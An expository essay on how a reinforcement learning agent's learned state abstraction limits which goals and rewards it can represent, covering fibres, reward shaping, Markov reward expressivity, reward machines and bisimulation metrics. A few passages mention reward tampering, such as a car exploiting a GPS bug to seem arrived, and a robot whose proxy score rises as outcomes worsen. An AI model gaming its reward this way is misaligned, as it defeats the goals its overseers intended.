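# How an agent's learned state abstraction limits the goals it can represent

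## Agents, rewards and learned states: the background

A learning agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts on a state, which is a short description computed from its observations that treats some different situations as the same. The task determines which differences the description should keep. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of a robot with a camera. Small differences between two images do not matter while the robot drives a car, but they matter a great deal when it buys a painting, because one of two almost identical canvases may be an original and the other a copy worth far less. Hutter added that only a one-to-one description, with a separate state for every different experience, would be sure to keep every feature that might be of interest, and such a description simplifies nothing.

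Suppose the robot learned its states while driving, and those states do not distinguish original canvases from copies. Its owner now wants it to collect originals. Any score the robot computes from its state alone will be the same for an original and its copy. This limit affects which goals an agent can represent over a given description, how it behaves when someone gives it a goal that depends on a distinction the description lacks, and what happens to its goal when the description changes.

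### Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the part that learns and decides, and the environment as everything else, including the source of the rewards.

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a discount factor $\gamma$, and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Abel's example is a grid from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, four squares wide and three high,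 with a wall on one square. The eleven free squares are the states and the four directions are the actions. The agent starts at the bottom left. Entering the top right square gives a reward of 1, entering the square below it gives −1, and either one ends the episode. All other moves give no reward.

A policy is a rule that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for every state. "Up along the left edge, then right along the top" is part of a good policy for this grid. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Abel uses 0.99, so delaying a reward by four moves multiplies its value by $0.99^4$, or about 0.961.

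The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The shortest route from the start to the top right takes five moves and only the fifth pays, so the start square has a value of 0.961 under the best policy. A Q-value scores a first action together with whatever the policy does afterwards. Bumping into the left wall from the start wastes one move, so its Q-value is $0.99^5$, about 0.951. For the best policy the two quantities define each other through the Bellman equations:

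$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr],\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

An agent with the correct Q-values can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In this framework the reward function represents the goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, only through the policies that the whole reward function ranks above others. Two reward functions with quite different numbers can therefore express the same preference. They also cite a 2021 theorem by Abel and colleagues, which shows that in some finite environments of this kind there is a set of acceptable policies for which no Markov reward gives every policy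 in the set a higher starting value than every policy outside it. Rewards therefore have limits even for an agent that sees every state in full, and compressing the states adds a further limit.

### Feature maps and fibres

In the grid, the squares are given as states, but a robot with a camera has only a history of images, actions and rewards. A feature map, or state abstraction, is a function $\phi$ that turns such data into states. Hutter's version maps the whole history $h_t$ to a state $s_t=\phi(h_t)$, while Abel's maps a detailed state to a simpler one.

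The fibre of an abstract state $x$ is the set of everything that $\phi$ sends to it:

$$\phi^{-1}(x)=\{s:\phi(s)=x\}.$$

Fibres never overlap, and together they cover all the raw states. Choosing a feature map therefore means choosing which raw states to group together, since the names of the resulting states make no difference.

Abel illustrates this with a wide hallway that has an exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, but only the distance along the hall matters for getting out, so $\phi$ can drop the other one. If the hall is $N$ squares wide and $M$ long, then $N\times M$ states shrink to $M$, and each fibre is one row of squares across the hall. The abstraction keeps everything the agent needs to reach the exit. Now suppose the agent should keep close to the left wall. Every fibre contains a square at the left wall and a square at the right one. *Reward Design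 for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) writes a reward that depends only on the abstract state as $R(s,a)=R_\phi(\phi(s),a)$. Such a reward must be the same in both squares, so it cannot favour either wall. Similarly, a policy that depends only on $\phi(s)$ picks its action by the same rule at both walls.

Good summaries can be very short. Hutter notes that in chess against a fixed opponent, the current board is enough. In classical physics, the positions of objects at two successive moments are enough, because velocity follows from them. Keeping the entire history is always sufficient but nearly useless, because the agent never sees the same history twice and so can learn nothing from repetition.

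The oldest way to obtain a feature map is to choose the features by hand, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as still common in robotics and autonomous driving. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) lists typical choices: the $x$ and $y$ position for a point moving through a maze, and forward speed plus angular momentum for a simulated running cheetah. The reward can then be any function of those features. In the maze, the agent can be rewarded for reaching or avoiding any spot, but not for moving gently. A poor choice of features can also remove information that the task itself requires. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives the example of a problem with a key and a door, where a map that keeps only the agent's location merges standing at the door with the key and without it into one state.

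Hutter proposed that the agent search for its feature map by splitting and merging states and scoring each candidate map on past experience. Most current systems instead train a neural network, the encoder, to serve as the feature map. Its output is a list of numbers called the latent state. Echchahed and Castro describe the usual arrangement, in which the encoder takes the last few observations and a second network computes actions or values from the latent state alone. Their example is a self-driving car whose encoder keeps traffic lights, pedestrians and the speed of other vehicles but drops the colour of the buildings. This is sensible for ordinary driving, but if a passenger asks to go to the yellow house, the latent state lacks the information needed to identify it.

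The word "fibre" applies only loosely to a trained encoder. Two images rarely produce exactly the same list of real numbers, so the encoder seldom merges situations in the strict sense. More often, it preserves the difference but leaves it too small or too entangled with other information for the later networks to use, which can have much the same effect on the agent's behaviour.

### Three places where a goal can sit

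*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid in which the agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks, and it matters where this is computed.

The reward can be computed outside the agent. A program on a nearby computer can count the stones and send the agent a number, and the agent need not understand anything about the count. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a game of 250 states in which the agent can suffer damage and collect prizes. The agent is told only which state it is in and how much reward it got, so at first it doesn't know what damage or a prize is. Designers have reason to be uneasy about this arrangement because, as *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*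 (2011) points out, people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. Everitt and colleagues imagine a car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

A reward can also count diamonds in the agent's latent state, which is its internal summary of what is probably the case. Everitt and colleagues call such a reward belief-based. Covering the camera with pictures of diamonds then earns no reward, provided that the summary still tracks the real diamonds. The summary must therefore represent progress on the task, but training it to predict future observations gives the agent reason to record that progress only if some possible observation would reveal it. *IMWM* (2026) describes a related failure. If training forces an encoder to keep only the minimum needed to predict the next state, the encoder can drop features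 that affect the reward but not the prediction, and even a perfect planner then fails when those features matter. The paper adds that the prediction loss alone does not force the encoder to drop them, because it does not penalise harmless extra information.

Or the goal can be a utility function over the agent's model of the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explained the idea with a case from home: Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, Hibbard believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and a wish for their happiness counts as satisfied on the strength of that belief, with no dog in view. Formally, let $q$ be the model that best explains the history $h$, and let $z$ be a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The utility of the history is then an average over what may be going on inside the model:

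$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned $q$, and so can only supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, and hope that they match some structure in the learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. This approach differs little from a belief-based reward, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard. The difference is that the goal in Hibbard's version refers to things in the model, such as dogs or diamonds, whereas a reward on the latent state may just be computed from a list of numbers.

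The limit applies directly wherever the agent computes the goal from its own description, so it applies to both the reward on the latent state and the utility over the world model. If the description merges originals and copies, neither function can assign them different values. In Hibbard's formula, however, $u_q$ may also depend on the raw history $h$, so a utility that used $h$ could recover a difference that the model had dropped.

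An outside signal escapes the limit, in a sense. An expert who checks provenance can pay the robot for originals and nothing for copies, whatever the robot's states look like. But the robot then has to learn from payments that seem to vary by chance. Abel defines the reward of an abstract state as a weighted average over its fibre,

$$R_\phi(x,a)=\sum_{s\in\phi^{-1}(x)}w(s)\,R(s,a),$$

with weights that sum to 1. Say that one canvas in ten is an original, that the expert pays 100 for an original, and that every canvas costs 20. Buying an original gains 80 and buying a copy loses 20, so the average is $0.1\times 80-0.9\times 20=-10$. The robot's best policy is to buy nothing. An agent that could tell the canvases apart would buy only the originals and gain 8 per canvas on offer. The signal carried the distinction perfectly well, and the robot could neither predict it nor plan for it.

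When an agent plans with a learned model, its learned states limit the goals it can represent even if the reward comes from outside. In *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, the agent learns a reward model that predicts the next reward from latent states and the action, and it plans over latent states that its own model predicts. During planning, the agent receives no outside reward and has only the reward model's estimate.

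Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured what an agent earns when the reward depends on something it fails to represent. In one task, the agent and the environment build a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half; otherwise the environment draws it at random. The only reward is 1 at the end if the number of 1s is even. An agent that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even wins three times in four, because it can always make the count even when it controls the last step and wins half the time when it doesn't. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible score.

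With a deliberately weak training algorithm, Allchin's agents scored 0.66 of the maximum, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations) distinguished odd from even barely better than always guessing the more common answer. The same type of network learned the distinction perfectly under direct supervision, so it had enough capacity to represent it.

Allchin also tested a stronger algorithm, which reached about 0.80 and encoded part of the missing state. On a similar task involving remainders after division by three, five times as much training with the weak algorithm raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe's reading improved too. On the odd-even task, the same extra training changed nothing. So an outside reward can sometimes push an agent to learn the distinction it lacks, and the painting arithmetic above holds only while the feature map stays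 fixed. A high score doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the distinction, because in rare cases Allchin found agents that earned high reward even though the probe failed to find the state.

Several lines of research that developed largely separately address this problem. State aggregation, which Abel traces to early work by Fox and Whitt on approximating dynamic programs, studies how many states an agent can merge before its decisions get worse. Reward learning tries to infer what people want from their actions and feedback, and must express the result in whatever features the machine has. Work on ontology identification looks for the parts of an agent's model that correspond to the things its goal refers to. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) applies some aggregation theory to current world models and warns that a latent state can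 predict future observations well and still lack distinctions that matter for reward. Interpretability researchers use probes and similar tools to find out which concepts a trained network represents.

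## How a state abstraction limits which goals can be stated

A robot whose state abstraction doesn't distinguish original canvases from copies has to give both the same score. More generally, let $\phi$ be a feature map and $R$ a reward on raw states. Some function $R_\phi$ satisfies $R(s)=R_\phi(\phi(s))$ for every $s$, so that $R$ can be computed from $\phi$, exactly when $R$ is constant on every fibre of $\phi$, that is, on every set of states that $\phi$ maps to the same value.

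To prove this, suppose $R_\phi$ exists and two states $s$ and $s'$ lie in the same fibre. Then $\phi(s)=\phi(s')$, so $R(s)=R_\phi(\phi(s))=R_\phi(\phi(s'))=R(s')$. Conversely, suppose $R$ is constant on every fibre. For each abstract state $x$, pick any raw state in its fibre and let $R_\phi(x)$ be the reward of that state. All states in the fibre have the same reward, so the choice doesn't matter and $R_\phi(\phi(s))=R(s)$. If the reward also depends on the action, the same argument works for each action separately.

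The rule holds for any function of $\phi(s)$, including a neural network of any size. It does not strictly apply when a trained encoder gives two situations slightly different representations, separated by a small distance $\delta$. But a reward that differs by 5 between those situations must then change at a rate of at least $5/\delta$, which is hard to learn when $\delta$ is tiny.

With $n$ raw states, a reward is a list of $n$ numbers, so the possible rewards form an $n$-dimensional space. A reward over $k$ abstract states has one free number per abstract state, so those rewards form only a $k$-dimensional subspace. Abel's hallway, for example, is five squares wide and twenty long. An abstraction that keeps only the distance along the hall reduces its 100 raw states to 20 abstract ones. This removes 80 dimensions, because each of the twenty rows loses four independent ways to prefer one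 square to another. If a goal just marks each state as good or bad, there are $2^{100}$ goals (about $10^{30}$) over the squares and $2^{20}$ (about a million) over the rows. Methods that allow only weighted sums of features can express even fewer goals.

When the true reward varies within a fibre, the designer has to choose one number $c$ for the whole fibre. To find the best one, minimise the squared error $\sum_s w(s)\,(R(s)-c)^2$ over the fibre, with the same kind of weights as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives

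$$c=\sum_s w(s)\,R(s),$$

which is the reward that Abel assigns to an abstract state. The error that remains is the variance of the reward inside the fibre, and no function of $\phi$ can reduce it.

### A pan that may be hot

Suppose a kitchen robot keeps a pan of water ready. The pan is full or empty and hot or cool, giving four raw states, but the abstraction $\phi$ records only whether it is full. The owner wants water available but has a small child, so the true reward per step is 1 for full and cool, −4 for full and hot, and 0 for empty. The robot cannot compute this reward because $\phi$ maps both full states to the same abstract state, even though their rewards differ.

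While the designer collects data, 10% of full pans are hot. The best single reward for "full" is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-4)=0.5$, and a robot that maximises this reward keeps the pan full. Later the robot learns to fill the pan from the kettle, which is faster than the tap, and the share of hot pans rises to 50%. The true average for a full pan is now $0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-4)=-1.5$, but the stated reward is still 0.5. If the kettle keeps the pan full for more of the day, the robot's score goes up.

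The number 0.5 was correct for the old behaviour. In general the true average is $1-5p$, where $p$ is the share of full pans that are hot, so filling pans stops being worthwhile once $p$ passes 20%. The robot's policy affects $p$, but the stated reward has no term for it. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for abstract models in general. If an abstraction merges two states that lead to different places, then what happens next depends on how the agent got there, and no Markov decision process over the abstract states reproduces the original faithfully. Refitting the number doesn't help the owner much, because no number for "full" makes the robot prefer the tap to the kettle. At a hot share of 50%, the new value is −1.5, and the robot stops filling pans.

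Theorists have bounded the damage. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers episodes of $H$ steps and bounds the value an agent can lose in one episode by treating each fibre as a single state:

$$H\,\eta_R+\tfrac{1}{2}H^2\,\eta_P.$$

Here $\eta_R$ and $\eta_P$ measure how much the rewards and transitions of merged states differ. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, and in the worst case no agent can avoid the loss. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives a guarantee for a designed reward that depends only on $\phi(s)$. If merged states differ in reward by at most $\epsilon_R$ and have the same transitions, the best policy under the designed reward loses at most $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the pan, with a reward gap of 5 and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 100,000, although no policy there can be more than 500 worse than another. The guarantee is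 useful only when merged states have nearly equal rewards.

### Rewards that differ in form but not in meaning

The constant-on-fibres rule is too strict for goals because it compares exact reward values, and reward functions with different values can rank policies the same way. Abel and Ho treat the reward function as the form of a goal and the ranking as its meaning, so two reward functions that produce the same ranking express the same goal. A goal is then expressible over $\phi$ if some reward computed from $\phi$ ranks the agent's policies as the goal does.

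A reward over the pan's two abstract states consists of a number for "full" and a number for "empty". Adding the same constant to both numbers shifts the value of every policy equally, and multiplying both by a positive factor doesn't change how the policies rank. Only the sign of the difference between the numbers matters, so fitting 0.5 rather than 0.1 made no difference to the goal. The two-dimensional space of rewards therefore contains just three goals: keep the pan full, keep it empty, or have no preference.

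Equivalence can also work in the designer's favour, because a reward that varies within a fibre may have an equivalent that does not. The best-known case is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the raw state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the additions cancel in pairs:

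$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The policy does not affect the starting state $s_0$, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except positive scaling may make a worse policy optimal.

For example, suppose the basic reward is 1 for every step with a full pan, and $\Phi$ is 1 when the pan is hot and 0 when it is cool. With $\gamma=0.99$, shaping adds 0.99 when the pan heats up, subtracts 1 when it cools down and subtracts 0.01 for each step it stays hot. The shaped reward depends on temperature, so no function of $\phi$ reproduces it. But if a robot heats the pan and lets it cool on the next step, it gains 0.99 and then loses 1, which is discounted to 0.99, so the shaping terms add up to zero. The shaped reward therefore sets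 the same goal as the basic reward, which $\phi$ can express.

The penalty for cooling is essential. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a marathon runner whose intermediate goal is to beat the previous day's time. If there is no penalty for slipping back, the best policy is to slip back and improve over and over. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a general test. Adding a reward preserves the ranking of policies under any original reward if and only if all policies do equally well under the added reward alone. A bonus for heating with no penalty for cooling fails this test, because a robot that keeps reheating the pan collects more of the added reward than one that leaves it cool.

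Skalse and Abate (2022) found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in a finite environment where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and $S'$-redistribution. The last of these moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward of that action in that state the same.

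Redistributing reward can make the owner's goal expressible in a simplified kitchen. Suppose every episode begins with an empty, cool pan and ends when the robot has filled it, and the kettle is always hot. The owner's reward depends on the full pan's temperature, which $\phi$ discards. The designer can instead assign a reward of 1 to the action "fill from the tap" and −4 to "fill from the kettle". These rewards depend only on the abstract state "empty" and the action, and they rank the policies correctly.

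This solution works only if the kettle is hot. If someone lets it go cold, the reward of −4 penalizes a harmless action. Shaping is more robust. As *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes, rewards related by shaping remain equivalent when the environment's dynamics change, because the cancellation above doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

Some goals that depend on more than the row have an equivalent reward that depends only on the row and the action, but most do not. In the hallway with four actions, expected rewards for state-action pairs form a space of $100\times 4=400$ dimensions. Rewards that depend only on the row and the action take up 80, and shaping with a potential on the 100 squares adds at most 100 more. This leaves at least 220 dimensions of rewards with no such equivalent. The count treats rewards as equivalent only if they rank all policies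 over the raw squares the same way. If the agent's policy also depends only on the row, there are fewer policies to rank, so more goals have an equivalent, but this is partly because the agent can no longer use the policies that would distinguish those goals.

### Goals about the past

Some goals cannot be stated even when the agent's state abstraction merges no states. Suppose a patient must take exactly one tablet a day, in the morning or in the evening. The states are morning and evening, and the actions are to take a tablet or skip it. The two acceptable policies, out of four fixed ones, are to take a tablet only in the morning or only in the evening.

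Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used this pattern, the logician's "exclusive or", to prove their theorem about the limits of Markov rewards. Such a reward looks only at the current step, and morning and evening alternate whatever the patient does, so the value of a policy is a morning part plus an evening part. Write $m_T$ and $m_S$ for the total discounted reward from taking and skipping in the mornings, and $e_T$ and $e_S$ for the evenings. Then

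$$V_{TS}+V_{ST}=(m_T+e_S)+(m_S+e_T)=V_{TT}+V_{SS}.$$

No Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't make such a reward possible in their two-state example. They also give the example of a grid whose states are positions, where the task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

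Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a policy is a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others captures any set of acceptable policies.

Still, tasks that no Markov reward captures are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and a smaller share of sets had one when the acceptable policies in each set differed more from one another. They checked each set with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear conditions. This works because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action.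 The program finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise shows that none exists. It could also test a state abstraction if equations were added requiring merged states to have equal rewards for each action.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a reward for the task, much as in the kitchen where the kettle might be hot or cold.

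What must a goal be like for a Markov reward to express it? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer this with five axioms. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The first four axioms come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the preference compares any two distributions, if only to rate them equal.
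- Transitivity: there are no cycles of preference.
- Independence: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, then mixing both with the same $C$ in the same proportion keeps that order.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility $u$ over histories, and a reward follows at once: pay the change in utility that each new step brings. In general, though, computing this payment takes a complete memory of the history. To obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. They state it as a preference between lotteries, and in terms of utility it amounts to

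$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr],$$

where $t\cdot A$ means that step $t$ comes first and then $A$ follows, and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the preference between two continuations, but it can never reverse it. All five axioms hold exactly when there are a Markov reward and a discount, possibly different for each step, that represent the preference.

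The tablet goal breaks the fifth axiom. Taking the evening tablet is better if the morning tablet was skipped, but skipping it is better if the morning tablet was taken, so the preference over the second step reverses depending on the first.

Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who holds the goal and observes more than the agent does. The axioms then apply to the designer's histories, so an owner with a thermometer can have a consistent goal about the pan and reward the robot from outside.

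### What memory can restore

The tablet goal becomes easy to express if the state records whether the patient has already taken a tablet that day. The designer can then give a reward of 1 in the evening if the patient has taken exactly one tablet that day. A reward machine is a systematic way to add such memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule that gives the reward in each machine state.

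In one example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. A reward machine for this task starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office in $u_1$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while reaching it in $u_0$ gives none. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without reward. The reward for reaching the office depends on whether the robot has already picked up coffee, so the reward is not Markov over positions alone. It is Markov over pairs of a position and a machine state, so ordinary learning algorithms work on these pairs.

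A reward machine has finitely many states, so its memory is finite. It can express any reward that depends on the past only through which of finitely many regular-expression patterns the history matches, such as "coffee, then office, with no decoration in between". It can count up to ten visits to a state using eleven machine states, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. Ordinary reward machines also give fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary randomly.

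A labelling function produces the events that drive the reward machine, and Toro Icarte and colleagues define it on raw states. If an agent has only partial observations, as in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), the labels have to come from those observations. If it has only the abstraction $\phi$, they have to come from $\phi$. A machine that should change state when the pan becomes hot will never do so if no label can record heat.

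The constant-on-fibres rule extends to agents with memory. An agent's memory is a function of its sequence of abstract states and actions, so two raw histories that produce the same sequence produce the same memory. With unlimited memory, the agent can compute a reward if and only if that reward is the same for all raw histories that share an abstract sequence. Memory thus splits the old fibres into smaller ones.

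For the kitchen robot, remembering its own last filling action may be enough. If 2% of pans filled from the tap are hot and 90% of those filled from the kettle are, the robot can use $1-5\times 0.02=0.9$ for a pan it filled from the tap and $1-5\times 0.9=-3.5$ for one it filled from the kettle, and it will go back to using the tap. But if a guest sometimes lights the burner under the pan without changing anything in $\phi$, no amount of memory will help.

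Memory also doesn't help with goals that break independence. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can break it by limiting an expected total. Suppose a cook wants to make as many meals as possible while keeping expected burns to at most one a day. Plan A gives 10 meals and 2 burns, and plan B gives 5 meals and no burns. Plan A exceeds the limit, so the cook prefers B. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the cook follows the plan or the kitchen stays closed. Plan A then gives 5 expected meals and 1 expected burn, which is within the limit, and plan B gives 2.5 expected meals, so the cook prefers A. Remembering everything that happened in a day doesn't remove this conflict, because the limit applies to an average over possible days.

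The discussion so far has taken the state description as given and considered which goals fit it. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, start from the goal instead. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects as cups because they can all be used for drinking. In their framework, distributions of experience that are equally good for the goal form one state. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to the same state. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to a different state from the rest.

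A description built for one goal keeps every difference that goal needs, but it may drop differences that a later goal needs. Suppose a walker who wants to reach the park later wants coffee as well. If they remember the individual routes, they can regroup them by whether they pass the café. If they stored only "reaches the park" for each route, they have to go out and learn again which ones do.

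## Bisimulation: which differences between states one reward makes count

Bisimulation is the general rule for which differences between states an agent's description can safely leave out when the agent has one fixed reward. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they give the same reward and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted the idea from the theory of concurrent programs to Markov decision processes in 2003.

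Suppose an equivalence relation groups the states into classes, and write $T(C\mid s,a)$ for the total probability of moving from $s$ into class $C$. The relation is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class satisfy

$$R(s,a)=R(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad T(C\mid s,a)=T(C\mid t,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every class $C$. Many relations meet this condition, including the trivial one that gives each state its own class. The useful one is the largest, which merges as many states as the condition allows.

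Suppose a robot is looking for a charger and stays permanently at the first one where it parks. A fast charger gives a reward of 1 per step and a slow one 0.8. The fast chargers are red or blue, and the slow ones are grey. A separate corridor leads to each charger, and the robot earns no reward while in a corridor.

The algorithm of Givan and colleagues finds the classes by repeated splitting. It starts with all states in one block. Differences in reward split this block into fast chargers, slow chargers and corridors. Next, the corridors split into those that lead to a fast charger and those that lead to a slow one. Nothing splits after that, so the robot needs four states. Colour never causes a split, because red and blue chargers never differ in their reward or in the block they lead to. If the owner gave the same reward everywhere, no step would split anything, and the robot would need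 only one state.

The four classes support more goals than the one that produced them. If the local power supply is overloaded and the owner now wants the robot at a slow charger, the new reward is still the same for all states within a class, so both conditions still hold under the new reward. The robot can therefore plan for it in the small model without loss. The same is true of every reward that depends only on the class and the action, and of every discount factor. However, a preference for red chargers cannot be expressed with these classes.

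A designer who expects such a preference can choose a different initial partition. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts with any partition of the states and splits it only as far as necessary. If the first partition already separates red from blue, the result has six classes, made up of three kinds of charger and one kind of corridor for each. This requires the designer to know in advance that colour may matter.

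### From equivalence to distance

Exact bisimulation is sensitive to tiny differences in rewards and transition probabilities. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) gives an example with four states and one action. If no state gives any reward, all four are bisimilar. If one gives even a tiny reward, two of the others remain bisimilar only if they have exactly the same probability of moving into it. In practice, these probabilities are estimated from data, and two estimates almost never match exactly.

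Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In a common form, which Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, also use, it is

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Bigl[\,|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\bigl(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid t,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the gap in immediate reward. The second compares the distributions over next states, using the Wasserstein distance $W_d$. This is the smallest total amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability $p$ from state $u$ to state $v$ adds $p \cdot d(u,v)$ to the total. Moving probability between similar states therefore adds little.

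The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, so it is a fixed point, a function that the formula maps to itself. We can find it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates why this works. Each application shrinks the largest disagreement between two candidate distance functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so there is only one fixed point and every starting guess leads to it.

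A fast and a slow charger differ by 0.2 in reward, and each leads only to itself. With $\gamma=0.9$, their distance satisfies $d=0.2+0.9d$, so $d=2$. The corridors that lead to them give the same reward, so they are $0.9\times 2=1.8$ apart. Two other corridors have unreliable signs. One leads to a fast charger with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.71, and otherwise both lead to a slow one. Exact bisimulation separates these two corridors completely, but their distance is only $0.9\times 0.01\times 2=0.018$.

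The equation for a red and a blue fast charger is $d=0+0.9d$, so the distance is 0. If a second reward gives 1 per step at red chargers and 0 at blue ones, the equation becomes $d=1+0.9d$ and the distance is 10, the maximum between any two states when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The chargers and the robot's movements are the same under both rewards.

Ferns and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much the best achievable value can differ:

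$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

The proof builds up the optimal values one step at a time. Suppose the values found so far for any two states never differ by more than the distance between those states. Then shifting a little probability from $u$ to $v$ changes the expected future value by at most that probability times $d(u,v)$, which is the shipping cost. Adding the reward gap and taking the action that makes the sum largest gives the bound for one more step. The bound is exact for the two chargers, which are worth 10 and 8.

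The bound can also be very loose. Suppose one room has a fast charger on the left and a slow one on the right, and a second room is its mirror image. Both rooms are worth 9 to a robot that acts well, but their bisimulation distance is 1.8 because "left" leads to different chargers. The lax bisimulation metric, which Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2008, lets an action in one state match a different action in the other, so the rooms are at distance 0. A robot that merges them on this basis needs a separate rule to translate actions between rooms, and it can no longer represent the goal of ending up on the left.

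*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) describes these distances as the outcome of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the gap in reward, and play continues from the new pair. When both play optimally, the challenger's total score is the original metric if the matcher must repeat the challenger's action, and the lax metric if the matcher can choose any action. The game also defines a distance without discounting, but that distance can be infinite, as it is for a fast and a slow charger whose rewards differ by 0.2 at every step forever.

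### Coarser ways to merge states

Bisimulation preserves a complete one-step model of rewards and transitions. An agent that only has to do well on one reward can merge more states. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman put five types of abstraction in order, and Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Bisimulation comes first, and each later type can merge more states but supports fewer other goals.

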